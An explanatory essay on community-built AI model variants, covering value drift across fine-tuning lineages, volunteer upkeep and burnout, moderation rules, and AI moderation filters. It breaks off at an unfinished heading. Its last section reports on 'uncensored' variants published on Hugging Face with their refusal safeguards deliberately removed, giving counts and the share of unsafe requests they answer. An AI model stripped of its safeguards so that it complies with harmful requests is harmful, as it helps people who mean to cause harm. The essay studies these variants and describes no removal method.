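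The secular and self-expressive lean that Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured in chatbots was strongest in English. Volunteers who work on English variants are therefore working where the skew is largest, which could help if any of them are trying to correct it. But a correction made in English may not carry over to other languages, as R1 1776's answers in Chinese showed. Malay or Hindi speakers would then get fewer variants made for them, along with English variants whose makers never checked the answers in those languages. A variant marked "English" may still answer in Hindi about as well as its parent did, so the label alone doesn't show that a model has lost a language.

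### How to tell whether a lineage's values drift

Laufer and colleagues studied what makers write about their models, not how the models answer questions. Labels and answers can change independently, so a variant could keep every label and still reverse its parent's stance on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances, but only within the training of single models. Studies of safety drift usually compare an upstream model with its direct variants. To show that values drift down a lineage, researchers would need to ask several generations of models the same questions.

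They would have to separate a shared direction from ordinary scatter. Suppose that each round of fine-tuning moves a model's average support for some position by a common amount d, plus an individual amount that is zero on average and typically about s in size. After n generations,

average movement = n × d

typical scatter = s × √n

If d is 0.02 and s is 0.05, the common movement is hard to see after one generation because the scatter is more than twice as large. After nine generations, support has moved by 0.18 on average, with a scatter of 0.15, and the direction would be clear with enough lineages.

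Comparing siblings worked for the labels but could miss slow drift. Under the same assumptions, the average squared distance is 2s² between two siblings and d² + s² between parent and child, so siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only when d is larger than s. In the example, they would be further from each other than from their parent, even though the whole family was slowly moving in one direction. Long chains are therefore a better test of slow drift than large groups of siblings.

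The researchers would also have to exclude variants whose makers meant to change the model's values, as Perplexity did, because a deliberate change isn't drift. They would need to take the usual precautions for measuring value skew, such as varying the wording and using a fixed reference population. Repeated tests of the same model would show how much of the movement is measurement error.

Merged models need a separate test because each has several parents, whose weights are combined, often by averaging. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their comparison of relatives for this reason, and found them much rarer than other kinds of variant. The test would be to question a merged model and its parents and see whether its stance falls between theirs. If it usually does, repeated merging would pull distinctive community models towards the middle. If it often falls outside that range, people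 who merge models could create a skew that none of the parents had.

A community can run a small version of the main test on its own model by saving a fixed set of questions and the first release's answers, then putting the same questions to every later release, including any built on a different upstream model. A record of how members decided hard cases would help them check whether the rules had drifted too. Members could then see a change while the people most likely to object to it were still around.

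## Who does the upkeep and why volunteers stop

To catch drift, somebody has to rerun the old questions on every new release. This is a small part of upkeep, the recurring work that keeps something usable after it is built. Volunteers will often give up a few weekends to train a first model, but upkeep never ends and is usually less interesting.

### What upkeep consists of

Reddit's moderation logs record this kind of work in detail. In *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) analysed logs from 126 subreddits, covering 64 kinds of action. Normally only a subreddit's own moderators can see its logs, but 84 of the subreddits used a bot to publish theirs, and the other 42 agreed to share theirs with the researchers. On an average day, human moderators removed about 2,300 posts and comments, approved about 2,200, changed the labels on about 800 posts, and banned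 or unbanned about 220 users. They edited a written rule only about three times a day. Bots performed 73% of all actions, mostly removals and official notices.

Much of upkeep is reviewing content and deciding to keep it. These approvals leave almost no public trace, so a member who notices only removals misses nearly half of the human decisions about content.

A model variant needs similar work:

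- **Cleaning data.** Volunteers read new training examples and take out spam, private details and slanted material.
- **Testing.** They check the variant's values, safety and general ability, in every language its users speak.
- **Answering reports.** When a user complains about an answer, they have to reproduce it several times to learn whether it reflects a fault or an unlucky draw.
- **Starting again.** When a better upstream model appears, volunteers usually have to train a new adapter for it and repeat all the tests.

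Members may also want to vote on their principles again. Tools such as Polis make voting easy, but *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that understanding the results in depth typically takes dozens of hours for each exercise.

### How the load grows

Suppose a project adopts R upstream releases a year, supports L languages and runs T tests in each. Every release takes 40 hours of retraining and data checks, and every test takes three hours to run and read. Users send ten reports a week, which take 15 minutes each, or 130 hours a year. The yearly load is then

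hours = R × (40 + L × T × 3) + 130

These figures are invented, but they show what happens when a project doubles its releases, languages and tests.

| | Small project | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream releases a year | 2 | 4 |
| Languages | 3 | 6 |
| Tests in each language | 4 | 8 |
| Hours of retraining and data checks | 80 | 160 |
| Hours of testing | 72 | 576 |
| Hours of answering reports | 130 | 130 |
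| Total hours a year | 282 | 866 |

A volunteer who gives five hours a week provides 260 hours a year. The small project needs roughly one such person, and the larger one needs more than three. Testing time grows eightfold because it is the product of the three numbers. The larger project could save time by testing only in English, but it could easily miss a fault like the one in R1 1776's Chinese answers. It could also skip upstream releases, but its variant would fall further behind each year.

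### What moderators' work is worth

The same three researchers put a price on Reddit's upkeep in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022). The logs show when an action ended but not when it began. If a moderator's previous action ended no more than 60 seconds earlier, the researchers counted the gap as working time. For other actions, they used the median time that moderator took over the same kind of task. They then used a statistical model to extend the results from 378 active moderators to the 21,522 they had identified across Reddit, and arrived at 466 hours of work a day in 2020. American moderators on the freelance site Upwork charged a median of $20 an hour, so

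466 hours × 365 days × $20 ≈ $3.4 million a year

This was about 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The estimate depends heavily on the wage used: it is $1.0 million at the median rate for freelancers in the Philippines and $4.4 million at the average American rate.

Li and colleagues call their estimate a minimum because the logs leave out messages to users, debates among moderators and time spent building bots. This unlogged work could be large. The estimate of 466 hours a day averages only 78 seconds for each of the 21,522 people, whereas moderators in one earlier set of interviews estimated that they worked two to three hours a day. Those interviewees were probably busier than most, but unlogged work may account for some of the difference.

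The work is also split very unevenly. In the sample, the median moderator spent ten seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest 10% did 68% of the work. This fits the prediction that a few volunteers will do most of a project's upkeep. The busiest may also serve several communities at once. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together oversaw more than 400 subreddits. One resignation can therefore leave several communities short of moderators.

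At eight hours a day, fewer than 60 paid workers could cover all the logged work. But new hires would lack the volunteers' knowledge of each community, so Li and colleagues think Reddit is unlikely to replace the volunteers altogether.

### Why moderators quit

In *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, Angela Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed volunteers who had moderated Facebook groups and subreddits. They traced the volunteers' distress to struggles with fellow moderators, harmful behaviour by the leaders of moderation teams and a lack of time. These experiences were correlated with the reasons people gave for quitting, but this doesn't establish that distress made them leave. A 2023 summary of the research by the University of Michigan School of Information, *Volunteer content moderators are likely to experience burnout, new study suggests*, also lists daily exposure to toxic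 behaviour as a cause of burnout.

The teenage Discord moderators interviewed for *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) also mentioned the difficulty of balancing moderation with the rest of their lives more often than exposure to harmful content. Some of their senior colleagues had coped by moving into higher positions that took less time and energy. This keeps experienced people in a project, but it can also leave most of the daily work to people with less authority.

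It is hard to say how common burnout is among volunteer moderators. *The Moderator Experience*, a page from IFTAS, a non-profit that supports them, reports that one in five respondents to a recent survey said they had experienced it. Many also had no formal guidance and nobody to share the work. Because people choose whether to answer such surveys, the figure could be too high or too low. The most exhausted moderators might be especially keen to respond, or too tired to.

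If conflict within the team matters as much as Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues' results suggest, better filters for toxic content will solve only part of the problem. They propose helping moderators deal with disputes among themselves. A group that builds a model around contested values may need this help more than most, because its reviewers will routinely disagree about religion or politics as part of the job.

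### Wikipedia's missing recruits

Burnout does not fully explain why volunteers stop. *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, a Wikimedia Foundation study by Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026), examined administrators on 284 language editions of Wikipedia. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of active administrators rose on about half the editions and showed no net change on a third. But it fell on 14 of the 21 editions with the largest groups of active administrators, including English, German, French and Russian.

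Administrator departures from those 14 editions stayed fairly steady from year to year, but on ten of them, too few new administrators arrived to replace those who left. The researchers also surveyed 805 current administrators on six editions. Of these, 86.9% said they rarely or never thought of quitting, although 95.8% had experienced conflict in the role. Most were proud of the work and thought it mattered.

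Whether to blame recruitment depends partly on the baseline. The number of administrators falls whenever departures exceed arrivals, so keeping people longer would help as much as finding new ones. The steady departure rate does show that these editions haven't had a sudden wave of resignations.

A survey of current administrators also misses many of the people most likely to have burned out, because they have already left. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues interviewed seven former administrators, whose reasons for stopping were similar to those in the Facebook and Reddit survey: less free time, conflict with other editors or administrators, and the pressure of administrative work. But the researchers looked mainly for people who still edited or attended Wikimedia events, got no replies from former administrators who had become completely inactive, and did not approach anyone who had been banned.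 Burnout could therefore be more common than the 86.9% suggests, even if it isn't getting worse.

The researchers also surveyed 2,244 editors who met the formal requirements but were not administrators. Among those with little interest in the job, 66% preferred to edit, 55% thought it would take too much time and 35% worried about conflict. In the Spanish edition, which had 13,694 eligible editors and 56 administrators, 79% of the eligible editors surveyed were slightly or not at all familiar with the selection process.

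That process puts people off too. Candidates answer questions in public while other editors argue over their record, and one former administrator called it "the worst week of my life". More than half of current administrators thought the job was too hard to get.

Careful elections make it harder for a faction to install its friends, as Serbian Wikipedia's voting rules did, but close scrutiny also discourages honest candidates. One way to ease this conflict is to hand out smaller powers. On Portuguese Wikipedia, trusted editors below the rank of administrator can block certain vandals for up to 24 hours. A model project could let newcomers approve test results in one language long before letting them publish a release. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues recommend gradual routes like these but did not test whether they produce more administrators.

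### Making appeals harder to send

A project can also reduce the work that reaches its volunteers. Reddit users banned from a subreddit can appeal with a single message, which a moderator may then spend a long time investigating. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with moderators to design a bot that asked banned users to name the rule they had broken, explain their behaviour and say what they would do differently. The bot hid each appeal from moderators until the user had finished, which typically took about five minutes.

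The researchers tested AppealMod for four months in 2022 on r/pics, a subreddit with more than 29 million members. They randomly assigned 880 appeals to the usual process or the new one.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals sent | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that received a reply | 263 | 105 |
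| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators saw 70% fewer appeals but granted nearly as many. People whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to make the extra effort to finish the form.

Whether the form hurt deserving users remains uncertain. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be due to chance, but with numbers this small, the true success rate could have fallen by as much as half or risen slightly. Atreja and colleagues also warn that the English-language form may have discouraged people with a different first language. They tested it in only one community.

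A project that maintains a model could ask anyone who reports a bad answer to include the prompt, the model version and an explanation of the problem. This would save volunteers a lot of guesswork. It would also favour users who write easily in the project's main language, though the project may most need reports from users who don't.

The moderators of r/pics wanted to use AppealMod, a bot that saves them work, for every appeal. Atreja and colleagues had not yet agreed, partly because they had no plan for maintaining and monitoring it.

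### Korean Wikipedia's writing tool

Another remedy is to help each volunteer do more. Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but, by one editor's estimate, only 2.5% as many active contributors. In 2025 a local editor, supported by the non-profit Wikimedia Korea, built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate and draft articles. Nearly everyone used it to translate from English.

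*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers WikiVault's first ten months or so. Only 55 editors used the tool, but they created 11.1% of the edition's new articles with it, and it accounted for 27% of all added text. Nearly 80% of these editors had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it. The tool therefore greatly increased what a small group could produce but did little to enlarge the group.

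It also moved the shortage from writing to reviewing. Some editors checked each translation before publishing, while others published first and planned to check later. Volunteers formed a team to review the backlog, but the backlog persisted, and one editor put it at 3,366 translations. In February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each person could use WikiVault. The editor who proposed the limit had feared that without it, others would demand a complete ban on AI.

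Articles created with WikiVault were 13.6 percentage points more likely than comparable new articles to have some text removed in their first week. That could mean more mistakes, but it could equally mean that authors were tidying up their own drafts.

The translated articles kept English Wikipedia's editorial choices. One Korean editor objected to articles that called an athlete "one of the world's best", a description the English edition accepts if a source supports it. The same editor had to correct Central Asian names that the English edition spelled in a Russian-derived form, and noticed more colleagues treating English Wikipedia's style as the right one. Song and colleagues interviewed only ten of the tool's users, so it isn't clear how many others shared this impression. Editors responded by organising events to write about Korean subjects.

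A community that asks a large company's model to write its training examples runs the same risk. The examples may arrive much faster than members can read them, and they may carry the defaults that members wanted to change. WikiVault's makers did take two precautions worth copying. Editors had to switch the tool on themselves, and every edit made with it carried a tag. A model project could similarly label AI-written examples so that members can find and remove them later.

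### Open models that rest on a few people

There is less evidence about the people who maintain open AI models, and most of it comes from individual cases. The best-known case is that of a developer known online as TheBloke, who published compressed copies of thousands of other people's models in 2023. These copies ran on ordinary computers, and many hobbyists waited for them before trying a new model. TheBloke stopped uploading them in early 2024.

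Other converters soon took over the work, because compressing a model follows a public recipe and requires no agreement about values. The maintainer of a community's variant would be harder to replace, because a successor would need the training data, the private test questions, and an understanding of why members had rejected certain examples. Unless someone has written those reasons down, a new volunteer could produce a working model that no longer reflects what the group decided.

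A larger group of contributors does not guarantee upkeep either. OpenAssistant had thousands of volunteers, but its organisers declared it complete in 2023. Its conversations are still available for training, but its models are long out of date. That was a reasonable end for a project meant to create data, but a community that relies on a variant every day would need someone to keep maintaining it.

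Some projects survive by becoming businesses. Chatbot Arena started as a university research project and later began selling evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Pay, AI agents and independence

Paying volunteers would ease the shortage of time. At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues used for Reddit, the 866 hours in the larger example would cost about $17,000 a year, although someone who can retrain a model would probably charge much more. Pay would do less to resolve quarrels within the team, which seem to matter as much as lack of time.

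A project's independence depends on who funds it. Wikimedia Korea funded WikiVault and shares its users' aim of a better Korean encyclopedia. If a model project got all its money from one AI company, the people running it would find it awkward to publish a test that made the company's model look bad, or to switch to a rival's model. Many small donors would give them more freedom, but somebody would have to keep asking for donations, which is also upkeep.

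Volunteers can also stop work without losing their income, which gives them a form of power that employees may lack. In 2015 Reddit moderators closed thousands of subreddits to the public in protest at poor tools and support. Li and colleagues note that the uneven split of work may give the busiest moderators especially strong bargaining power. That power can protect a community from a company, but it also gives those few moderators power over its other members.

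AI agents can take over much of the technical work, such as retraining an adapter, compressing it and running the tests. If they reduced the human time for each test from three hours to 30 minutes, the larger project's workload would fall from 866 hours a year to 386. People would still have to decide what counts as a good answer and correct the agents when they got this wrong. Reddit's much simpler bots already create this kind of work. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined disputed decisions in 24 subreddits where a bot acted first and a human made the final decision. In 93% of these cases, a human had directly reversed a bot's removal.

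Agents may reduce a project's dependence on its busiest volunteers but increase its dependence on the agents' makers. If one company's model cleans the data, writes the tests and grades the answers, that model's value skew can enter at every step, much as English Wikipedia's did through WikiVault. Running an open-weight agent on its own computers would protect a project from price rises and sudden changes to the service. But that agent would have a value skew too, so members would still need to check a random sample of its decisions themselves.

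Agents could also hide the loss of volunteers. When people maintain a variant, it becomes outdated after they leave, and its users can see that something is wrong. Agents could keep releasing new versions for years after the last member stopped reading the variant's answers.

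## How volunteers enforce rules, and what moderating a model can change

When members find bad answers in a variant, someone has to decide how to handle them and any contributor who keeps submitting slanted training data. Volunteers can remove a contribution or block an account, but they can't fine anyone or take them to court, so they depend mostly on people accepting the rules as fair.

### Ostrom's principles

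The best-known account of how such groups get people to follow rules comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems managed by the people who used them. Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked everywhere, but successful groups had very different rules, so she looked instead for broader features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked. The table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists the eight principles she published in 1990. The right-hand column here shows how each might apply to a model.

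| Ostrom's principle | Possible equivalent in a model project |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Everyone knows which model and data the rules cover, and who may change them |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | People who donate computing power or time get a fair share of its use |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Users vote, as well as the people who train the model |
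| Monitors are users or answer to them | Members can replace the evaluators |
| Graduated sanctions | A first slanted submission earns an explanation, and repeated ones a ban |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A contributor can appeal to someone other than the reviewer who said no |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organise | The organisation that pays for the servers doesn't overrule members' votes |
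| Several layers of organisation | Each language team settles its own cases under shared rules |

A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported the principles. Ostrom's laboratory experiments suggest why it matters that people help make the rules. Groups of eight invested tokens in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it, and they overused it badly. When members could pay to fine one another, they overused it less but lost much of the benefit to excessive fines. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the possible maximum, even after paying the fines. In a related experiment in Colombia, some villagers could talk to each other, while others couldn't but faced an outside limit with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers who could talk took less from a shared forest.

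Forte, Larco and Bruckman argue in *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* that Wikipedia's governance became more decentralised as the site grew, which theories of shared resources predict. But Shaw and Hill found that power became more concentrated as wikis grew. Both could happen at once if a large site hands decisions to smaller groups and a few people come to dominate each group.

A model differs from a fishery because copying it doesn't use it up. Reviewers' time and the capacity of a shared server can run out, so the rules have to protect them. Boundaries are also harder to maintain because volunteers can't cut off access to copies that people have already downloaded, whereas irrigators can close a gate to someone who takes too much water.

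### Posting the rules

Some moderators worry that displaying rules will scare newcomers away. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment that tested this on r/science, a Reddit forum that then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. The full results appeared in a journal in 2019.

In a 29-day study of 2,190 discussions of research papers, Matias posted a notice at the top of some and left the others without one. The notice, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and gave the number of moderators. The moderators changed the forum's code to hide the notice from themselves so that it couldn't influence their decisions.

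Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points and increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average. People who feared harassment may have felt safer joining in. Matias could observe only those who commented, so the experiment can't show whether the notice changed people's behaviour or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway.

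The notice probably didn't save the moderators any work. If newcomers posted 200 comments without the notice, moderators would remove about 95. With it, newcomers would post 340, and moderators would remove about 134. The forum would gain roughly 100 acceptable comments, but moderators would have about 40 more to remove. A model project that wants new contributors might accept that trade, but one short of reviewers might not.

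A newer experiment had less success with a vaguer message. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), researchers set up six political discussion forums on Reddit and randomly assigned recruits to them for four weeks. Two forums emphasised civility, two paid people to take part and two did neither. The civility messages did little, according to Particle News' *reddit field experiment shows power users skew political discourse*. With only two forums in each condition, one lively argument could hide a modest effect. The messages were also far less specific than the r/science notice about what moderators would remove. A page for submitting training examples should probably list the grounds for rejection instead of asking people to be respectful.

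### Rules that members like

Rules can also affect what members think of the people who run a community. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* used an AI model to sort 3.8 million posts and comments about how subreddits were run. On average, 11% were positive, 57% neutral and 32% negative. The researchers then compared communities with and without each kind of rule, weighting them so that both groups had a similar mix of sizes and topics.

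In the roughly one-fifth of communities with rules about who may take part, the positive share was 1.83 percentage points higher. Rules about formatting posts, labelling them, advertising and engaging with other members were also associated with better opinions, while rules that mentioned bans were associated with worse ones. Favourable comments were more common in communities that told members what to do ("be nice"), and unfavourable comments were more common in those that told members what not to do ("don't be mean").

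These are correlations, and a community already full of conflict has more reason to write rules about bans. The AI model that classified the rules was also least accurate on two of the kinds that seemed most popular, rules about who may take part and about engaging with others. Still, rewording a rule takes almost no effort. A project could tell reviewers to "keep answers that respect the user's faith" instead of "reject answers that insult religion", as long as both wordings lead to the same decisions.

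### How often moderators disagree

Moderators often disagree about how to apply a rule, even a clearly worded one. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 subreddits over five years. They counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

They report that one in seven cases was disputed, but that figure is the share of actions that belonged to disputed cases. Every disputed case involves at least two actions, so by their totals, at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed. Real disagreement is probably more common than that, because most comments received only one decision, so any disagreement from other moderators went unrecorded. All the subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and many were political, so other subreddits could have more disputes or fewer.

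Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting or spam. They disagreed more often about trolling, harassment, hate speech and brigading (when users of one forum arrive in a group to disrupt another), all of which depend on intent or context.

Many disputes began with crude keyword filters. In one case, a bot removed a light-hearted comment because its author had used the word "europoor", which was on a list meant to catch racism. But the paper's figures for the bots' share of disputes are hard to reconcile. It reports that 54% of disputed actions involved only humans, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human.

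Human moderators who overruled another human moderator had served 51 days longer, on average, than the person they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small gap for a role that people can hold for years, and longer-serving moderators may feel freer to overrule others.

In a community fine-tuning project, software could reject duplicates and badly formatted examples. But at least two people would need to judge whether an answer to a grieving user is comforting or preachy, and they would need an agreed way to settle disagreements. If a single reviewer decides each case, the project will have few recorded disputes and no measure of how much its reviewers disagree.

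### Giving the rules to a model

Volunteers who run a model for their community can moderate its answers without retraining it. They can add an instruction that the model receives with every question, or have a filter check each answer before the user sees it. A heavily used model produces too many answers for people to review, so the filter usually has to be another AI model.

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a policy the user writes. In one tool, described on Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy becomes the model's standing instruction, the model reasons about the text, and its reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A community can change a rule by editing a sentence in the policy. The larger version, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.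 The smaller version has 21 billion and fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many hobbyists own.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, if there were five policies and mistakes on them were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

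TechInformed reports that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on some complex risks, and that running the model on everything may be too slow or expensive. The multilingual test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* covered the model's behaviour as a chatbot, so it doesn't show how well the model applies a policy to text in Malay or Hindi. A community would need to test it on a few hundred of its own cases before relying on it.

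Alipour and colleagues gave six general-purpose models a subreddit's name, description and rules, along with one comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. On their measure, random guessing would score about 0.5. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.61 on decisions that human moderators had made without dispute and 0.51 on cases they had disputed among themselves. It was therefore almost no help with the disputed cases, where volunteers would most want a second opinion.

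The test was hard because the models saw only the comment, not the conversation around it. About 40% of the logged decisions concerned whole threads, so a comment may have been removed for reasons that didn't appear in its text. In disputed cases, the "correct" answer was whichever decision came last. A newer model that could read the whole thread might do much better on ordinary cases, but it still couldn't identify a consensus where the moderators had none.

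Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, make several objections that don't depend on the models' accuracy. They offer arguments rather than an experiment:

- **Other instructions may come first.** Commercial models give priority to their developer's instructions over those of later users, so a community's rule may lose out to one it can't see.
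- **Volunteers lose practice.** Moderators learn what their community cares about by judging cases, and they would do less of that.
- **The rules may change to suit the machine.** If the model misreads a rule, people may reword it until the model copes, even if the new wording is further from what they meant.
- **A model can't answer for a decision.** Someone who appeals needs a person who can take responsibility.

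The first objection is weaker when a community runs an open-weight model on its own server, because the volunteers write the standing instructions themselves. However, the developer's training still affects how the model interprets those instructions. The other three objections apply to any model. Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI should only assist human decisions. A small project could follow this advice by using a filter to hold back doubtful answers and having volunteers review a sample of those answers and every appeal.

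### Recognising what members value

A filter that only detects violations can't identify which acceptable answers members would like best. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise comments that Reddit communities had valued. It used 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half with scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%. It measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a low-scoring one, so guessing gets 0.5.

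| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Assuming that less toxic comments are more valued | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, shown only the comment | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also shown the community's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Gemma (4 billion parameters) with an adapter, shown only the comment | 0.65 |
| The same Gemma, also shown the description and the comment being answered | 0.71 |
| A small text classifier trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
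| The same classifier trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need to learn from a community's own data and that better prompts won't be enough. Their results support this, since Gemma did better than the far larger GPT-4o after training on members' votes. But training separately for each community beat pooled training by only 0.01, so the classifier apparently learned mostly what Reddit users in general like.

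With plain prompts, the large models missed more than 80% of the valued comments, including inside jokes, casual humour and personal experience. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. It asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half the comments in the test were, so a model that took the question literally would tend to answer no too often. The top rows and the classifier rows aren't strictly comparable, because the prompted models answered only "high" or "low", while the classifiers gave probabilities, which usually raise scores on this measure. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and stronger models than GPT-4o now exist.

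The first row of the table shows that choosing the least toxic comments was slightly worse than choosing at random, so a strict civility filter could remove some of what members most enjoy.

### Agreeing on meanings first

These tests assume that a community already knows what it wants. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dutch Wikipedia's editors asked for an AI model to rate the quality of articles and discovered that they didn't know what they wanted. English Wikipedia had such a model and a detailed quality scale, but the Dutch editors didn't want to copy that scale. They had definitions only for the very best and very worst articles, and had been discussing the levels in between since 2004 without agreeing.

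The developers, working with a few editors, made up a crude five-level scale, from A down to E, and trained a first model on it, expecting it to be wrong. They then posted the model's ratings of 100 articles and invited editors to criticise them. One editor objected that an article rated C met the length requirement but wasn't any good. Complaints like this led to a better scale, which editors tested on another 100 articles, with three people rating each.

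The raters disagreed on 56 of the 100. Much of the discussion was about a rule that any article above the lowest level must have at least one source. Some editors had applied this strictly and marked down good articles that gave their sources in an older style. The group moved the requirement up a level and accepted looser forms of sourcing. The developers then trained a third model on 160 articles, and it chose the right level 80.8% of the time.

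A volunteer also ran a page where anyone could report ratings that looked wrong. Each week, the volunteer discussed the reports with editors and sent the developers a summary. A report could lead the developers to fix the model, the editors to change the guideline, or the person who had complained to see why the rating was right.

Concrete mistakes produced agreement where years of general discussion had failed. This supports CIP's advice to start from bad answers instead of principles. But the agreement was among editors who chose to take part, and the developers and the volunteer who ran the page helped write the paper. Halfaker and colleagues also resolved many of the raters' disagreements before training the final model, which made its task easier. Editors who disagree about sources still share the aim of a reliable encyclopedia, while people who disagree about whether a chatbot should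 mention God may not share any aim.

### What a filter cannot add

Even if a community agrees on its rules and has an accurate filter, filtering only partly corrects a skew. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to people who have lost someone. Four offer religious comfort and 96 are secular, including ten that dismiss religion. Removing those ten makes the model less offensive to believers, but it raises the share of religious answers only from 4% to 4.4% (four of 90).

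The volunteers could instead have the model write several drafts and let the filter pick a religious one when the user would want it. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' tests, about 15% of sets of four answers contained a traditional one, which implies roughly a 4% chance for each answer if the answers are independent. At that rate, the model would have to write about 17 drafts to have an even chance of producing a traditional one that the filter could choose (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

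This is optimistic, because a model's drafts for the same prompt aren't really independent. A model may sometimes give traditional answers to questions about weddings but never to questions about careers. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being traditional on a fifth of prompts and no chance on the rest. A set of four drafts would still contain a traditional answer about 15% of the time. But increasing the set to 17 drafts, or even 1,000, would raise that only to 20%, because on the other 80% of prompts there would be no traditional drafts for the filter to find.

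The filter's mistakes also matter more when the answers a user wants are rare. If 4% of drafts are traditional and a filter judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time, about as often as Zhang, Milli and colleagues' AI judge did, then out of every 100 drafts it will pass about three traditional ones and 19 others. Only about one in seven of the answers it selects would be what the user wanted.

An instruction can do better because it changes what the model writes. Asking for diverse values did this in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiments. But an instruction can only draw on what the model has already learned. If the model has learned little about how a particular community mourns, it will write the same general condolences however the volunteers word the request, and they will have to train it further.

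## What hosting platforms can enforce over published models

Volunteers can filter a model's answers on a server they run, but once they publish a variant, anyone can download it and run it without the filter. Only the hosting platform can then restrict downloads. Most platforms have rules about what people may upload, and two kinds of variant show how well those rules work. The first is a safeguard-removed variant, which someone has deliberately changed so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, unlike a variant that lost its safeguards through safety drift. The second is an image generator trained to depict a particular real person, usually without that person's consent.

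### Counting safeguard-removed variants

Three studies of Hugging Face give very different totals for uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 as of July 2025, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

Most of the difference comes from compressed copies, which people upload as separate entries. Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 of them. Without them, about 2,950 models remain, close to the 3,471 originals in the later report, which counted another 8,164 compressed copies separately. More than half of the models Sokhansanj identified were in a format meant for home computers, so that total probably includes many copies too.

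The definitions also differ. Lin and colleagues counted all models that lack adequate safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose pretrained model from Mistral that never had any. The dates matter too, because production has sped up. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, makers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025 and about 338 a month after new software made the work easier.

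None of these totals is exact. The 3,471 figure comes from search results sorted by an AI model, and nobody checked the sorting against human judgement. Lin and colleagues checked their method, but they found candidates mainly by searching for telltale words, so they would have missed many models whose makers didn't mention the change.

Safeguard-removed variants are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 of them, which is about 1.7% of the 700,000-plus language models they use for comparison. The 700,000 figure dates from June 2024 and their count from July 2025, so the share they could detect was probably lower.

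These variants answer most harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the 20 it tested complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. In a test by Lin and colleagues, models without safeguards answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. The researchers' software counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the counted answers may have been useless.

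### From upload to report

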